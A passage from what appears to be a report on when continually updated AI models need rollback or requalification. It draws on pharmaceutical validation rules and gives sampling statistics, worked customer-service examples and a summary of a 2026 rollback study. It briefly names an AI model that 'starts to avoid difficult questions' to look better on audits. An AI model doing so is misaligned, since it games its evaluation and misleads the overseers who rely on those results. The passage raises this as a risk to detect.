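When a system's total distance from its last qualified version exceeds the cap, there may be no single update to undo. Users can keep using the current version while the company tests it, unless there is other evidence of harm. The company should run the full set of tests, because the changes could have affected anything the system does.

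Rolling back to an earlier version does not help if only the inputs have changed. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a study by de Vries and others in which a software update to mammography equipment tripled the share of women that an AI system recalled for more tests. The AI had not changed, so an earlier version would probably have had the same problem. The hospital needed new decision thresholds and evidence that they worked on the new images.

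If a grader fails, its grades can't show whether the model is good or bad. Annex 15 requires manufacturers to validate the test methods they use in qualification for the same reason. If the system learns from its grades, the company also has to find the versions trained on the faulty grades.

A single severe failure, such as a leaked address, justifies action even in a week with only five failures, because an average would hide it. Before rolling back, the company should try the same request on the old version, which may leak the address too. The company then needs about 30,000 cases to test for leaks, but it can skip testing unrelated abilities.

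Numerical triggers can look strict and still be badly chosen. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraudulent business deposits, suggests a retraining alert when the 30-day average of a performance score falls more than 5 per cent below the baseline, or when a statistical test for changes in important inputs gives a result below 0.01. The bank's staff would have to approve the retraining, and nobody had yet deployed the procedure.

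The input test would raise many false alarms if the bank ran it often. If it tested each of 20 independent inputs once a day, it would have an 18 per cent chance of an alarm on any day when nothing had changed. Retraining may also be a weak remedy, because the proposal is to use the last 12 months of labelled data. If fraudsters changed their methods a month ago, about eleven-twelfths of that data would predate the change.

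### A confirmed breach and an unapproved data source

Suppose that after the signal of 18 failures, the company grades another 1,200 answers from the paused version and finds 78 failures, or 6.5 per cent. A model with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would do this badly only about 1 per cent of the time, so the result confirms the breach and the company should roll back.

The usual audit would need three weeks to grade 1,200 answers, which is too long to wait for confirmation. At 100,000 questions a week, a failure rate of 6.5 per cent means 4,500 more failures a week than the baseline rate. The company should therefore bring in extra graders after the first signal. It can also give the current and old versions the same recent questions, and roll back early if the old version is clearly better.

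An unapproved data source requires action even if the audit looks good. Suppose the company buys another shop, and the nightly retraining starts to include that shop's customer conversations without approval. The company must then act even if the next audit finds only seven failures.

That result does not show that the new data are harmless. The other shop may have had a more generous refund policy, which the model could now copy. If 1 per cent of questions concern large refunds, the audit contains about four. Getting all four wrong would raise an average week from 8 failures to about 12, well below the 17 that trigger a signal.

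Bhandari argues that the training data are part of a model's configuration, so a model trained on different data is a different model. A close parallel in manufacturing is a change of raw material supplier. The Global Harmonization Task Force advises considering how such a change affects the process and the product, and says that parts of the qualification may need repeating because the interaction between the material and the process may not be fully understood.

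The company should therefore pause learning, return to the last version trained without the new conversations, and check the labels, policies and private information in those conversations. If it still wants to use them, it can train a new version and test it separately on refunds and other affected topics, as well as on a general sample. It does not need to repeat tests of parts that the new data cannot affect, such as the software that records each answer.

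### The cost of proof

To requalify the customer-service model, the company has to show that the model's failure rate is below 5 per cent. As with the broken tablets, the smallest test that can show this with 95 per cent confidence has 59 cases and allows no failures.

The test needs only 59 trials, but a model with a failure rate of 2 per cent, which comfortably meets the requirement, would pass with a probability of 0.98^59, or about 30 per cent.

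After such a rejection, staff will be tempted to test the model on another 59 cases. Over ten attempts, a model with a 5 per cent failure rate has a 39 per cent chance of passing at least once. Annex 15 similarly forbids factory staff from cleaning and retesting equipment until the residue results are acceptable.

A larger test can allow some failures and give the same protection against a bad model.

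| Test cases | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a 2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% |
| 234 | 6 | 81% |
| 400 | 12 | 94% |

The 400-case test is the best choice here because the company already grades that many answers a week. The company must set the number of cases and allowed failures beforehand, and use cases that the model has not trained on. The cases should also come from different users. In the earlier example, 400 answers to questions from 40 users, ten each, carried only about as much information as 210 independent answers.

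A model closer to the limit is harder to requalify. One with a true failure rate of 3 per cent meets the requirement but passes the 400-case test only 58 per cent of the time. The company can then run a larger test or improve the model, but it should not relax the limit after seeing the result.

### When a large improvement is a trigger

A sudden improvement should trigger an investigation, as Rotalinti and colleagues also hold, but not automatically a requalification. The grader may have become more lenient, the test cases may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have started to avoid difficult questions.

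The p chart in the weekly audit has no lower limit, but the company can treat a week with one failure or none as a reason to regrade some of the answers and check whether the sample was unusually easy. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, such a week occurs about once in 350 weeks, slightly less often than a false alarm at the upper limit.

If the improvement is real and the intended use is the same, the old claim that the model fails less than 5 per cent of the time is still true, so the company need not requalify the model. But if the company wants to rely on the improvement, for example by no longer having staff approve refunds, it is making a new claim that the old tests did not support. It should then requalify the model for that use.

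An improvement in one measure can come with a loss in another. For example, a medical model that starts catching more disease may also send more healthy people for unnecessary tests. An unexpected gain is therefore a reason to rerun the checks on everything the model was supposed to preserve.

### What a rollback restores

A rollback restores the old model but not the conditions in which it passed its tests. If the refund limit has risen from £50 to £100 since the last qualified version was trained, the old model will handle an £80 request wrongly.

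The effects of the bad version also remain. It may have paid refunds it should have refused, or left false notes in an agent's memory, and its conversations may already be in the data for the next training run. The company has to correct the refunds, remove the false notes and keep the conversations out of training.

The old version therefore needs a test on current cases. In an emergency, the company can restore it as soon as it does better than the faulty version, because that reduces the harm. The company can call it validated only after it meets a higher standard, such as passing the 400-case test on this month's questions.

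*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful rollback is in practice on 13 data streams, eight real and five made by adding known changes to real data. Its policy retrained a model only if a detector had signalled, enough labels had arrived and accuracy had fallen by a set amount. Otherwise, it alerted the staff. Each retrained model first handled a fifth of the cases and then all of them, while the old one stayed ready. The policy rolled back if the new model did worse than the old one by a set margin, did worse than always guessing the most common answer, or received corrupted inputs.

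When the penalty for one retraining was no higher than for one wrong prediction, removing the policy's trial stage, and rollback with it, improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. Even on the stream designed to show the value of rollback after corrupted inputs, the policy lost to simpler ones that just retrained. When the penalty for retraining was higher, the policy beat all three alternatives at once (retraining at every detection, retraining on a schedule and never responding) on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties.

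This is good evidence that rollback and trial stages delay useful updates, but weaker evidence against using them where failures can be serious. The study counted every wrong prediction equally, so leaking someone's address would count no more than giving a clumsy answer.

The experiment also supports using different rules for pausing retraining depending on the cause. After corrupted inputs, the policy blocked retraining until the inputs had been clean for a while or a time limit ran out. After retraining produced a poor model, the policy imposed a separate pause but allowed earlier retraining if accuracy fell severely. On one additional data stream, the system resumed adapting under the cause-specific rule but not under a single fixed waiting period. The researchers designed that test after seeing earlier results, so it needs repeating.

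### Updates that arrive before the tests finish

If a model changes daily and requalification takes a week, the live model is seven updates newer than the tested one by the time the result arrives. However often the company repeats the test, each result will apply to a version it no longer uses.

The delays are easy to underestimate. Sadeghian and colleagues first calculated that their policy needed 4,790 cases to respond to a change, but they had left out the wait for labels during the two trial stages. The corrected figure was 6,390 cases, which would take 16 weeks at 400 labelled cases a week. If the right answers changed every three months, the system would not finish adapting to one change before the next.

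One solution is to let a copy of the model learn while users keep the last qualified version. Each week, the company freezes the copy, tests it and releases it if it passes. Users get improvements a week or two late, but the test results apply to the model they are using. This would not work for Cursor's Tab, which needs users' reactions to each new version.

A company could also release updates while their tests are still running. Drug makers similarly use concurrent validation, in which they sell batches before validation is complete. PIC/S accepts this only in exceptional circumstances, when the benefit to patients significantly outweighs the risk, and the manufacturer must decide to do it in advance. Each batch must still meet all its acceptance criteria. FDA warns of the consequences if qualification fails after patients have received the product. A company that released every daily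 update before testing finished would be routinely using a procedure meant for exceptional circumstances.

If a system cannot wait for full requalification, the company should make a narrower claim. It can qualify the update procedure and a range of measured behaviour, run short tests on each version, and limit how far each version may differ from the last one that passed the full tests. This provides evidence about how the system is managed and how its versions perform on average, but does not fully qualify the version in use. If the company keeps postponing the full tests, it should slow the updates. PIC/S regards repeated extensions and missed deadlines in change control as possible signs of "a lack of control or inadequate resources".
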